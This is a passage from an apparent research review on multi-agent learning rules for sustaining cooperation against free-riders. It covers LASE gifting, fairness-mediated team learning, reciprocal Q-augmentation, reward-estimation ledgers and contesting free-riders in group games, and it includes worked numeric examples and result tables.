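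A co-player may have an easier way to attract gifts within an episode. It could step toward an apple that the LASE agent wants and then step back. It loses nothing by the first move, and the second may look better than expected. Since the weights don't reflect how much a move matters, even a trivial retreat can earn a sizeable fraction of the LASE agent's reward. The trick works only if the LASE agent earns reward at that step, which limits it in Cleanup, where the agent earns nothing while walking between apples. Kong and colleagues didn't test any co-player trained to attract gifts in these ways.

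### Partners that change, and groups of free-riders

The experiments also did not include a defector that reforms. The formula suggests that LASE would forgive it at once, because the size of a gift depends on the co-player's current action, and cooperation earns the largest gift when LASE expects defection. This would help to restart cooperation after a mistake, but it would also reward a co-player for having defected first.

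Other researchers' tests with changing partners could be adapted for LASE. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) includes environments where trust falls three times as fast after defection as it grows after cooperation, and one of them is about recovery after a crisis. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents worked with a partner that was reliable for three games and then failed twice. Claude Opus checked this partner's work nearly twice as much as that of a partner that never failed. A similar experiment with LASE would record its gifts to a partner before, during and after a period of defection.

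The experiments also did not test LASE in groups with several committed free-riders. The first had only one scripted defector, and the three selfish learners in the second could all respond to gifts. If every co-player were a scripted apple collector, gifts would not change anyone's behavior. The LASE agent could then clean the river alone and compete with three others for the apples, or leave it dirty and earn nothing.

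A lone LASE agent would also have less influence in larger groups. With eight players, a cleaner could get at most a seventh of the LASE agent's apples, even if nobody else received any. Kong and colleagues' eight-player results come from self-play, where seven agents could share apples with the same cleaner.

Kong and colleagues ask what would happen if agents could refuse gifts. Agents would have little reason to refuse them in their version of Cleanup, where game rewards are never negative. But a LASE agent gives away a fraction of whatever reward it receives at that step, and in other games that reward could be negative. If one co-player caused the LASE agent a loss of 2 just as another did something helpful, the helpful co-player would receive part of that loss as its gift.

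## Learners that shift between joint payoff and fairness

A LASE agent gives to a co-player based on the co-player's actions, regardless of how much the co-player earns. Fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL) is a learning rule that compares the two players' payoffs. While the payoffs are about equal, an FMTL learner tries to raise their total. When one player gets ahead, the learner tries to close the gap. It makes no gifts, so it can be generous only by cooperating. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2021) proposed the rule and found that a single FMTL learner can usually lead a selfish partner to cooperate.

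### The weighting rule

The players in these simulations use memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Each strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift are both examples. After each repeated game, a player may consider a small random change to its strategy. It compares the average payoffs from the old and new strategies against the partner's current strategy, and switches only if the new one is better by the player's own objective.

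A selfish learner's objective is its own payoff, π_X. An FMTL learner has two objectives and picks one of them at random each time:

- joint payoff: maximise π_X + π_Y
- fairness: minimise |π_X − π_Y|

The probability that it picks joint payoff is

ω = exp(−(π_X − π_Y)² ÷ (2σ²))

where σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, ω is 1 when the payoffs are equal, 0.61 when they differ by 0.1, and only 0.01 when they differ by 0.3. The learner treats a gap in its own favour the same way as a gap in its partner's favour, so fairness can require it to give up a lead.

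McAvoy and colleagues' main example is the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the partner gains 2. The payoffs are R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. The players' joint payoff per round is the sum of their cooperation rates, and the gap between their payoffs is three times the difference between those rates. A player therefore achieves fairness by cooperating as often as the partner does, and raises the joint payoff by cooperating more.

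### An FMTL learner with a selfish partner

Suppose X is an FMTL learner, Y is a selfish learner, and both start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so X uses only the joint payoff as its objective and accepts a change that makes it cooperate in 5% of rounds. X now gets −0.05 a round and Y gets 0.10. At this gap, X uses fairness as its objective about two thirds of the time, which favors cooperating less.

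Y has no reason to change yet. Cooperating lowers Y's payoff by 1, and X's cooperation in the next round raises it by 2. Y therefore gains from cooperating only if X is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after Y cooperates than after Y defects.

X can reach that point without planning to. While Y always defects, X's reply to cooperation doesn't affect anyone's payoff. But a random change can alter every part of X's strategy at once, so this reply drifts whenever X accepts a change in its reply to defection. It starts at zero, so it can only drift upward from there, while fairness keeps the reply to defection low. Eventually the two replies differ enough for Y to gain by cooperating.

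The table shows one possible route to cooperation, calculated from the weighting rule. For simplicity, X responds only to Y's last move, and Y cooperates at a fixed rate.

| Stage | X cooperates after Y cooperates | X cooperates after Y defects | Y cooperates | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Chance that X picks joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
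| X rewards cooperation | 70% | 5% | 0% | −0.05 | 0.10 | 32% |
| Y starts to cooperate | 70% | 5% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 90% |
| Y cooperates more | 70% | 5% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| X catches up | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Both always cooperate | 100% | 5% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Y considers only its own payoff throughout. In the fourth row, Y cooperates more often than X, so X earns more and now has to cooperate more to make the payoffs fairer. X does this mainly by rewarding Y's cooperation more reliably, which gives Y a stronger reason to keep cooperating.

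If X ignored Y's payoff, it would never take the first step, because cooperating with a defector lowers X's own payoff. If X cared only about the joint payoff, it would take that step but keep going until it cooperated whatever Y did, and Y would have no reason to stop defecting. In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, selfish learners did exploit partners that cared only about the joint payoff. Learners that cared only about fairness ended up with equal payoffs but often defected a lot, and combining fairness with selfishness worked little better than selfishness alone.

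### Other partners

Two FMTL learners can reach mutual cooperation more easily, because neither has to make cooperation profitable for the other. Suppose again that X starts to cooperate in 5% of rounds, so that X gets −0.05 and Y gets 0.10. Cooperating now serves both of Y's objectives, since it closes the gap between their payoffs and raises the joint payoff. Once Y also cooperates in 5% of rounds, each gets 0.05, and both go back to raising the joint payoff. They can continue until both always cooperate and each gets 1.

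The rule also implies how an FMTL learner would treat partners that never learn, although McAvoy and colleagues don't report simulations with a committed defector or an unconditional cooperator. Against a committed defector, the learner would be equally likely to pick either objective at a payoff gap of about 0.12, which occurs when it cooperates in 4% of rounds. It would therefore keep cooperating in a few per cent of rounds and lose a few hundredths of a point per round on average. It wouldn't stop completely, because equal payoffs would lead it to try cooperating again, and these attempts would let it detect that a defector had started to cooperate.

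Both objectives would lead an FMTL learner to cooperate fully with an unconditional cooperator. Judging by its equations, a LASE agent would instead exploit such a partner.

### Results in eight games

McAvoy and colleagues ran the donation game from 100,000 pairs of random starting strategies. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.999, so it lasted 1,000 rounds on average. Learning stopped when neither player had accepted a change in 10,000 steps.

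Two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs and in mutual defection in nearly all the rest, so on average they earned little more than 0. Almost all pairs with at least one FMTL learner cooperated, and each player earned about 1. When both players began by always defecting, two selfish learners never escaped mutual defection, while pairs with an FMTL learner reliably did.

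The next table shows how often pairs came close to the best joint payoff in this game and seven others. In the hero game, the players do best when they choose different moves, but they disagree about who should make which move.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Two selfish learners | One FMTL and one selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (donation game) | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | Over 99% |
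| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worst | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% |
| Stag Hunt, milder | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% |
| Stag Hunt, harsher | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | 3, 0, 9, −1 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Hero game | 1, 3, 2, 0 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In the second game, two players who take turns cooperating average 4 each, compared with 3 if they both always cooperate. Pairs with an FMTL learner learned to do this in nearly every run, although nothing in the rule refers to taking turns. In the last two games, selfish learners already earned the highest total but usually split it unequally. Adding an FMTL learner raised the share of runs with roughly equal payoffs from 22% to over 99% in Snowdrift, and from 32% to over 99% in the hero game.

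FMTL does worst in the third game. Mutual defection gives a total of 6, and a player that cooperates alone reduces it to 5, so neither of an FMTL learner's objectives favours cooperating first. McAvoy and colleagues prove that a player maximising the joint payoff can get stuck in mutual defection exactly when (S + T)/2 is no greater than P. Two FMTL learners can get stuck too, because both would have to change at the same time. The improvement from 3% to 20% comes from runs that never settled on mutual defection. The harsher Stag Hunt has the same problem.

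These results also depend on σ, which the researchers tuned separately for most games by trying 100 values and choosing the one that earned the FMTL learner the most. They report similar, though not always optimal, results with σ = 0.25 in all their main examples. But σ is measured in units of payoff, so, like the maximum payment in LIO, it has to suit the scale of the game. If every payoff were ten times larger, σ would have to be ten times larger as well.

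### Why selfish learning is unstable

Until its partner learns to respond, an FMTL learner earns less than it would by defecting. To find out whether this early loss is worthwhile, McAvoy and colleagues treated the choice of learning rule as a game. They estimated what each rule earns against itself and against the other after a given number of learning steps. They then used these estimates in the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which types that earn more than average become more common.

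In the donation game, the result depends on how long the players learn before the model compares their payoffs:

- With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning takes over.
- With somewhat more, whichever rule is common enough at the start wins.
- After about 60 steps, FMTL takes over, even if only one learner in a thousand uses it at first.

Selfish learners die out in the last case even though they never earn less than their FMTL partners. A selfish learner does well when it meets an FMTL learner, but in a mostly selfish population it usually meets another selfish learner, and both end up defecting. A rare FMTL learner in that population gets its selfish partners to cooperate, so it earns more than the selfish learners around it.

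With enough learning, FMTL also took over in the other prisoner's dilemmas, both Stag Hunts, and the Snowdrift game where mutual cooperation is best. It had no real advantage in the last two games in the table, because selfish pairs already earned the highest total and the replicator equation does not depend on how evenly a pair divides it.

The model assumes that partners stay together while they learn, which gives an FMTL learner time to benefit from a partner's change. Selfish learning can work much better without fixed pairs. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021), selfish learners meet many partners briefly and learn a little from each. Together they can reach the highest possible average payoff, even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The instability result therefore applies to lasting pairs, but not to selfish learning in general.

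### People playing against programs

McAvoy and colleagues also looked for signs of selfish learning in people, using data from an earlier experiment, *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014). In that experiment, 60 students played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told that their opponent was a program. Each round paid €0.30 for mutual cooperation and €0.10 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, that player received €0.50 and the other received nothing.

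The programs used memory-one strategies that link the two players' payoffs. With the strongly generous program, a person's payoff fell below €0.30 a round by a third as much as the program's did. With the strongly extortionate program, a person's payoff rose above €0.10 a round by a third as much as the program's did. In both cases, people earned the most by always cooperating, and each cent their cooperation added to the program's payoff added a third of a cent to their own.

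Selfish learners should therefore have learned to cooperate equally with the generous and extortionate programs, but people who cared about fairness had a reason to treat them differently. Full cooperation with the generous program gave both players €0.30, while full cooperation with the extortionate one gave about €0.19 to the person and €0.37 to the program. Sixteen people played each of these two programs.

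| Program | Cooperation in the first three rounds | Cooperation in the last three rounds | Cooperation over all 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly generous | 31.3% | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| Strongly extortionate | 31.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% |

In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, a selfish learner came to cooperate with both the extortionate and the generous program, while an FMTL learner fully cooperated only with the generous one. People's behavior looks much more like the FMTL learner's. People also lost money by cooperating less with the extortionate program. Hilbe and colleagues estimated that a drop of 10 percentage points in cooperation cost the person 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. With milder versions of the programs, the difference in cooperation was smaller (64.8% against 39.5%) and not statistically significant.

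The results are strong evidence against quick, purely selfish learning, but they don't show that people use FMTL. People may instead have just copied the program's previous move. They cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of rounds after it had defected, and the extortionate program defected more often.

People may also have needed more time to learn what paid best. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether people knew they faced a computer. Cooperation with the two programs became similar (68.4% with the extortionate one and 64.5% with the generous one) only when people knew this and played 500 rounds. McAvoy and colleagues cite this study as showing that the difference disappears once people know, but it remained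 in 60-round games even when they knew. Some of the original difference may therefore reflect slow learning, but extra time alone didn't remove it. People who played 500 rounds without knowing they faced a computer still cooperated less with the extortionate program.

### Beyond two players with visible payoffs

An FMTL learner must tell whether a change would raise the joint payoff or narrow the gap between the two players' payoffs, so it needs information about its partner's payoff as well as its own. In the simulations, it calculates both payoffs exactly from the players' strategies. McAvoy and colleagues point out that a learner only needs to know whether a change is an improvement, not by how much. But an agent in a grid world would have to judge this from noisy rewards while its partner was also learning.

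Equal payoffs are also a poor measure of fairness when the players' positions differ. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, but X's cooperation raises Y's payoff by 2 while Y's raises X's by 5. If both cooperate, X gets 4 and Y gets 1, which counts as very unfair under the original rule. McAvoy and colleagues' modified rule instead compares each player's payoff with what that player would get if the two swapped strategies. Mutual cooperation then counts as fair, and over 99% of runs with a selfish partner reached the best outcome. The modification works only if each player's moves have a clear counterpart among the other's, which would be hard to establish for an apple picker and a cleaner.

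McAvoy and colleagues caution that in larger groups each individual has less effect on the others, and that players can punish a defector only by withholding cooperation from everyone. Evidence from people also suggests that selfish learning matters more in groups. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022), 616 people played a public goods game in groups of four. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points a round faster among players who saw only their own earnings than among players who saw only others' contributions. If disappointment with free-riders had been the main cause of the decline, contributions should have fallen faster among the players who saw what others contributed.

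Fairness could work differently in a group, as in the earlier public goods game, where four players each have 1 to contribute and the pot doubles. Suppose that each player adds up the gaps between its own payoff and everyone else's, which is one simple way to extend the rule. With one free-rider and no gifts, the three contributors end with 1.5 each and the free-rider with 2.5. If one contributor stopped, it and the free-rider would each get 2, but the other two would get only 1. The sum of its gaps would rise from 1 to 2, and joint payoff would fall. It would therefore keep contributing whether it was pursuing fairness or joint payoff, and the free-rider would keep its advantage.

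With two free-riders, the contributors end with 1 and the free-riders with 2. If one contributor stopped, it would close its gaps with the two free-riders and open only one, with the remaining contributor, so stopping would be fairer. The last contributor would then be behind all three other agents and have even more reason to stop. Cooperation could therefore end once a second agent free-rides, although the group would tolerate one free-rider indefinitely.

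## Judging partners by their behaviour when their rewards are hidden

An FMTL learner has to know whether its partner earns more reward than it does, and D3C agents broadcast their rewards to one another. Outside a simulation, an agent can usually see what others do but not how much reward they get from it. It then has to judge from their behaviour whether to be generous, as LASE does with its friendliness estimate. It also has to act on that judgement, because an agent can predict perfectly what a free-rider will do and still keep cooperating with it.

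### Accurate prediction without withdrawal

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that predict a partner's next move from its past moves. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions they expect to bring preferred outcomes and reduce their uncertainty. Each agent has a fixed prosocial weight, λ, which it applies to the payoffs it expects. The agents played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0.

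When both agents had the same weight, they cooperated with each other in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. But when an agent with a weight of 0.6 met a self-interested one, exploitability (the absolute difference between the two agents' cooperation rates) was 1.00, and the first agent earned 4.99 less per round than its partner. The paper's discussion section gives slightly lower figures, 0.98 and 4.9. An exploitability of 1 means one agent always cooperates and the other never does, but 0 can mean either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so the measure is only useful alongside the payoffs.

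In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated, so it earned nothing while its partner earned 5 a round. It cooperated in at least 97% of rounds with every scripted partner, and both players did well only when the partner played tit-for-tat (2.98 each).

Accurate prediction didn't help because of the payoffs. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by only 3. The agent should therefore cooperate with a partner it is sure will defect if λ is above 0.2, but with one it is sure will cooperate only if λ is above 0.4. If an agent with λ = 0.3 always took the option it valued more, it would cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, which is the opposite of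 selective withdrawal.

Predicting the partner's behaviour can't replace the weight λ either. When two agents modelled each other but had λ = 0, both defected in 96% of rounds. Planning further ahead helped when the partner reciprocated. With λ = 0.3 and a tit-for-tat partner, an agent cooperated 47% of the time when it planned one round ahead and 95% of the time when it planned two.

Albarracin and colleagues propose that agents adjust λ during play, using the estimate they already make of their partner's own weight, but have not implemented this. With these payoffs, the adjustment would have to be large. An agent that lowered its weight from 0.6 to 0.3 would still cooperate with a committed defector. An agent whose weight had dropped below 0.2 would have to raise it above 0.4 before it cooperated fully with a partner that had stopped defecting.

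### Reciprocal Q-augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, give the agent a second policy to switch to, instead of an adjustable weight. Their agent sees the state of the game and its partner's actions, but only its own reward. It learns a value function Q(own action, partner's action), which estimates its future reward. To estimate its partner's interests, it swaps the roles and computes the value it would expect if it were in its partner's place. It then learns two policies, one for each of these values:

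cooperative value = Q(own action, partner's action) + α × Q(partner's predicted action, own action)

defecting value = Q(own action, partner's action) − α × Q(partner's predicted action, own action)

The constant α sets how much the partner's estimated interests count and can differ between the two policies. A separate network predicts how the partner will respond to each action. Because of the minus sign, the defecting policy is harsher than a selfish one and gives up some of its own reward to reduce the partner's.

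Swapping roles makes sense only if both players have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same way, though the sizes of their payoffs can differ. The method reached the best total in a prisoner's dilemma where one player's payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the other's were 9, 7, −2 and −4.

To decide when to switch from cooperating to defecting, the agent keeps a running total. At each step, it takes the value it would have expected if its partner had followed the agent's own cooperative policy, subtracts the value it expects given what the partner actually did, and adds the difference to the total. The total never falls below zero. When it passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for K steps, resets the total to zero, and then returns to cooperating.

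The rule is a simpler version of the one used by amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins agent, which needs its partner's rewards during training. Morri and colleagues' agent measures its own loss instead of its partner's gain, and the designer chooses the threshold and K.

Their prisoner's dilemma gives both players 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In this invented example, one-round rewards replace long-run values, the cooperative policy cooperates 90% of the time, the threshold is 5 and K is 3. A cooperating agent then expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Its total falls by 0.3 when its partner cooperates and rises by 2.7 when its partner defects.

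| Round | Agent | Partner | Change in total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | +2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | +2.7 | 5.1, then reset to 0 |
| 5 to 7 | Defects | Either | Not counted | 0 |
| 8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | −0.3 | 0 |

The agent overlooks one defection, but not a second soon afterwards. A partner that always defected would get 4 in two rounds and 1 in the next three, an average of 2.2, so it would do better to cooperate and get 3. The agent would average 0.6 against such a partner, less than the 1 it would get by always defecting, because it keeps offering to cooperate. A careful partner could also defect in every tenth round without triggering the switch, and average 3.1.

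### Results with learners, and a problem between two switching agents

Morri and colleagues tested the switch against a selfish learner trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without the switch, an agent with only the cooperative policy averaged a reward of 0.7 in the prisoner's dilemma, while the PPO learner averaged 3.7. The next table shows the pair's joint reward with the switch. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and the player with the lower number gets a bonus at the other's expense.

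| Game | Two PPO learners | Switching agent trained beforehand, with PPO | Switching agent still learning, with PPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The switching agent therefore got a learner that would have defected to cooperate, even when both were learning at the same time. These results don't cover a committed defector, which would keep defecting no matter how often the agent punished it.

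In the tests among cooperators, pairs of agents that had only the cooperative policy reached the best total in all three games. Two switching agents could have more trouble, because each might mistake the other's punishment for defection. Suppose both use the settings in the example, and the first agent starts to punish in round 5. By the end of round 6, the second has met two defections, so its own total is 5.4 and it punishes from round 7 to round 9. The first agent returns to cooperation in round 8, meets two defections, and starts punishing again in round 10, and this cycle would repeat indefinitely.

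A threshold of 6 and punishments of two rounds would prevent the cycle, since two defections raise the total only to 5.4. Constant defection would still yield less reward than cooperation (2.8 a round against 3). But the agent would then let a defector exploit it for three rounds instead of two before responding.

The switch was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which players can also zap each other. The switching agent mostly punished by zapping, which also kept its partner from cleaning. Together the two scored 16 on average, compared with 18 when the agent had only the cooperative policy and 14 for two PPO learners, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the three. Morri and colleagues restrict the method to two players, where the agent always knows who defected and can punish that player alone.

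### Estimating others' rewards from one's own

Mohamed and colleagues' agents estimate their peers' rewards by applying a model of their own reward, and can do this for several peers at once. In Clean Up, for example, an agent that gets 1 for eating an apple estimates that a peer also gets 1 for eating one. The agents don't see one another's rewards, but during training they need one another's observations and actions, which is more than an onlooker would normally have.

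The estimates replace true rewards in existing prosocial objectives, such as a penalty for unequal rewards. In five-player Clean Up, selfish PPO learners collected a total of 248 apples per episode. Inequality-averse agents collected 1,353 when they used estimates, and the poorest of the five got 252. When they used true rewards, they collected 964, and the poorest got 96.

The agents that used estimates also credited each peer with the reward they expected it to earn later. Without this look-ahead, a peer that is cleaning seems to be earning little until the apples grow, and an agent that dislikes being ahead stops eating. The look-ahead doubled the total reward, which could account for the whole difference, so the result doesn't show that estimates are better than true rewards.

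Like a fixed prosocial weight, these objectives respond to how much a peer has, and not to how it got it.

### The standing ledger

Mohamed and colleagues also gave some agents a memory of past episodes, which they call a standing ledger. Each agent records a running average of its own return per episode and of its estimate of each peer's return. From these averages it calculates how far ahead it has been:

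ahead = a ÷ (a + c)

Here a is the agent's average lead over its peers, where its lead over any peer that has done better counts as zero. The scale c is the size of the agent's average return plus the mean size of its peers' average returns. The agent then reduces each of its positive rewards r by κ × ahead × r, where κ sets the strength of the effect.

In a three-player version of Yang and colleagues' Escape Room, two agents must pull the lever (−1 each) so that the third can leave (+10). If the same agent always leaves, its lead over each of the others is 11 and c is 10 + 1 = 11, so ahead = 0.5. With κ = 4, a setting Mohamed and colleagues used, its reward for leaving becomes 10 − 4 × 0.5 × 10 = −10, which gives it a reason to pull the lever and let another agent leave. Once the agents' averages are equal, it gets the full reward again.

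The ledger helped agents take turns in the five-player game. Without it, the same two agents left in every episode, and the other three always lost reward by pulling the lever. With it, one version of the method led the agents to take turns pulling the lever in all eight runs, and even the worst-off agent gained 1.27 an episode. The group earned 13.1 out of a possible 17 because the agents had no way to agree on who should pull. Exactly three of the five must pull, and on the first step this happened only 18% of the time, as expected if each agent chose independently. In Clean Up, where cleaning is continuous work, none of 24 ledger settings was clearly better than having no ledger.

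The ledger can record free-riding, but it gives an agent no way to respond. It affects how an agent treats its peers only by discounting the agent's own gains when it is ahead. If one player never pulled the lever, the others' ledgers would show it far ahead, but the discount applies only to an agent that is ahead. It would restrain the free-rider only if the free-rider used a ledger too, and a selfish learner has no reason to do so.

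### When agents value things differently

The reward estimates are accurate only if the same events reward every agent equally. Mohamed and colleagues tested unequal rewards by making each apple worth 2 for two of the five Clean Up agents and 1 for the other three. If a high-value and a low-value agent each eat 100 apples, both estimate that their rewards are equal, although one has earned 200 and the other 100.

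The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and earned about twice as much reward. But the same thing happened when agents could see one another's true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the wrong estimates cause. The poorest agent still did better with estimates than with true rewards (224 against 117 under inequality aversion). The method would do worse if different events rewarded different agents. For instance, a peer that was rewarded for the act of cleaning would appear to get no reward for it.

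Limiting each agent's view to a 15×15 area of the map caused a more obvious failure. The inequality-averse agents with look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up, although their estimates of immediate rewards were as accurate as before, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true ones. The look-ahead caused the failure, as it had to judge a peer's prospects from an unfamiliar part of the map. It also ruined cooperation among agents that saw true rewards. A version that used the estimates to weight policy updates, instead of adding them to the reward, still collected about 1,280 apples.

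### Contesting a free-rider in a group

Language-model agents have the same problem with free-riders as the cleaners in Cleanup. In a similar game in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones and scored 5.43 points more per round than they did.

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies a game that does allow a targeted response. At each of 100 steps, six agents choose whether to claim one unit of a resource or yield it. A sole claimant gets the whole unit. If m > 1 agents claim it, they waste a fraction c and each gets (1 − c)/m. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has collected the least so far.

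A free-rider that always claims gets everything if the others yield. If the worst-off cooperator contests the claim, each of the two gets (1 − c)/2. The method relies on this leverage, which exists whenever c is below 1. But it is a poor defence for cooperators to claim every time, because this wastes c at every step even when there is no free-rider. They must infer the number of free-riders from behaviour and contest only as much as necessary.

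Savcı's agents share one policy network, called CAN, which uses public facts about every agent, including how much each has collected and how often each has claimed. They train against a growing collection of free-riders that have learned to exploit earlier versions of the policy. The free-ride factor in the table is a lone free-rider's share of the resource divided by a fair share. A value of 1 means the free-rider took a fair share, and 6 means it took everything.

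| Fraction wasted (c) | What each of two claimants gets | Free-ride factor, free-rider that learns | Free-ride factor, free-rider that always claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

Without free-riders, the agents wasted at most 3% of the resource, so they passed the test of cooperating with prosocial peers. They also deterred free-riders that could learn. At c = 0.5 and 0.9, such a free-rider almost never claimed in the first three quarters of the game, then claimed about 65% of the time in the last quarter, when the others had little time left to respond.

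A committed free-rider ignores this deterrence. At c = 0.9, it took about 65% of the resource because contesting its claims brought the cooperators almost nothing. In another game, where the richest claimant always wins, a poor agent gains nothing by contesting, and the free-ride factor was about 5.5.

When c is 1, contesting destroys the whole unit. Simple scripts that punished any agent with a high claim rate limited learning free-riders to a fair share, while the learned policies let them take 1.8 times that. Detecting free-riders was not the main problem. Savcı attributes the difference to credibility, since the scripts always punished and the learned policies punished only with some probability.

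### One free-rider in a large team

The same network can run in teams of any size, so Savcı tested the six-agent policy in larger teams without retraining it. At c = 0.3, a lone free-rider in a team of 24 had a free-ride factor of only 1.85. At c = 0.9, the factor rose from about 2.5 with six agents to 8.8 with 24 and 20.2 with 48.

These last figures mean that the free-rider took about 42%, 37% and 42% of the resource. The share it took hardly changed as the team grew, while its fair share fell from 17% to 2%. If the defence had worked equally well in every team, the free-rider would have taken a smaller share in larger teams.

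Savcı attributes the problem to the difficulty of detecting a single free-rider in a large team. The policy takes a weighted average of the evidence about all the agents, so one agent's behaviour counts for roughly 1/N in a team of N. In the team of 48, the cooperators claimed almost nothing for about the first 30 steps, and the free-rider could collect whole units. The policy transferred well across team sizes when one in six agents was a free-rider, and the factor fell from 2.5 with six agents to 1.5 with 48.

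The policy did better when it also tracked the single most suspicious agent and who had claimed on the previous step. This reduced the factor from 20.2 to 6.9 in the team of 48. Savcı gives an approximate formula for the part that remains when detection takes L of the game's T steps:

free-ride factor ≈ N × L ÷ (L + (T − L)(1 − c))

Suppose detection takes two steps out of 100 and c = 0.9. The free-rider collects 2 units, and the other 98 steps deliver only 9.8 units in total because agents are contesting them. The free-rider therefore gets 17% of the total, which is a fair share in a team of six but about eight times a fair share in a team of 48. At c = 0.3, the same delay gives it only about 1.4 times a fair share in the team of 48.

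### False alarms and slow detection

An agent that needs less evidence before punishing a partner responds to defectors sooner but punishes more cooperators by mistake. The agents in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* have explicit settings for this trade-off. They judge a partner only by their own accumulated reward, cooperating while it is above a threshold and defecting while it is below. In one game, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. The threshold in that game was based on the average reward with a defector and the reward that 90% of simulated cooperative games reached, and was set 95% of the way from the first to the second. With a higher threshold, the agents would detect defectors sooner but punish more partners that were just unlucky. A punished partner can restore cooperation faster by giving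 the agent extra reward, whereas the switching agent in Morri and colleagues' method ignores anything its partner does during a punishment.

Rare but large harms are especially hard to detect from one's own rewards. In a version of the video game Pong, scoring a point makes the other player lose 2/p points with probability p, so the average loss is always 2. If p is 0.1, a player whose opponent has scored five times has a 59% chance of having lost nothing. In short games of this kind, defectors could exploit the reward-based agents but not amTFT, which evaluates a move by its expected effect instead of its actual outcome.

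False alarms become more common when an agent watches more peers. If each cooperator has an independent 1% chance of looking like a free-rider during a game, an agent with 5 peers will wrongly suspect at least one of them in about 5% of games, and an agent with 47 peers will do so in about 38%. Savcı's improved policy is exposed to this problem because it tracks the most suspicious agent. Savcı's figures for the improvement come from teams with a real free-rider, so they don't show whether it also causes more false alarms. A stricter standard of evidence would prevent false alarms but bring back some of the delay.

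How much evidence an agent should require depends on how much it would lose from each kind of error. In Savcı's game, suppose a cooperator's claim collides either with a free-rider's or, if there is no free-rider, with another cooperator's. Contesting gains the cooperators (1 − c)/2 in the first case and loses them c in the second. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a free-rider is above 46% at c = 0.3, or above 95% at c = 0.9. This means the cooperators should wait longest when c is high, which is also when each step of delay gives the free-rider the largest advantage.

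Large groups can detect some things faster by pooling what their members see. In *Social Discounting Enables Fast and Reliable Collective Escape* (2026), simulated groups of 20 detected a threat 2.6 times as fast as a lone individual with the same 1% rate of false alarms. As the group grew, members had to give less weight to their neighbours' reactions to keep false alarms from becoming more common. Pooling helps when members have separate evidence. Savcı's agents would gain little from it because they all see the same public record, but agents that each see a different part of a map could gain more by exchanging reports. However, a free-rider can also exploit communication. In the language-model cleaning game, communication raised the total from 10.18 to 11.27 when a deceptive agent had joined three benevolent ones, which gave the deceptive agent more to take.
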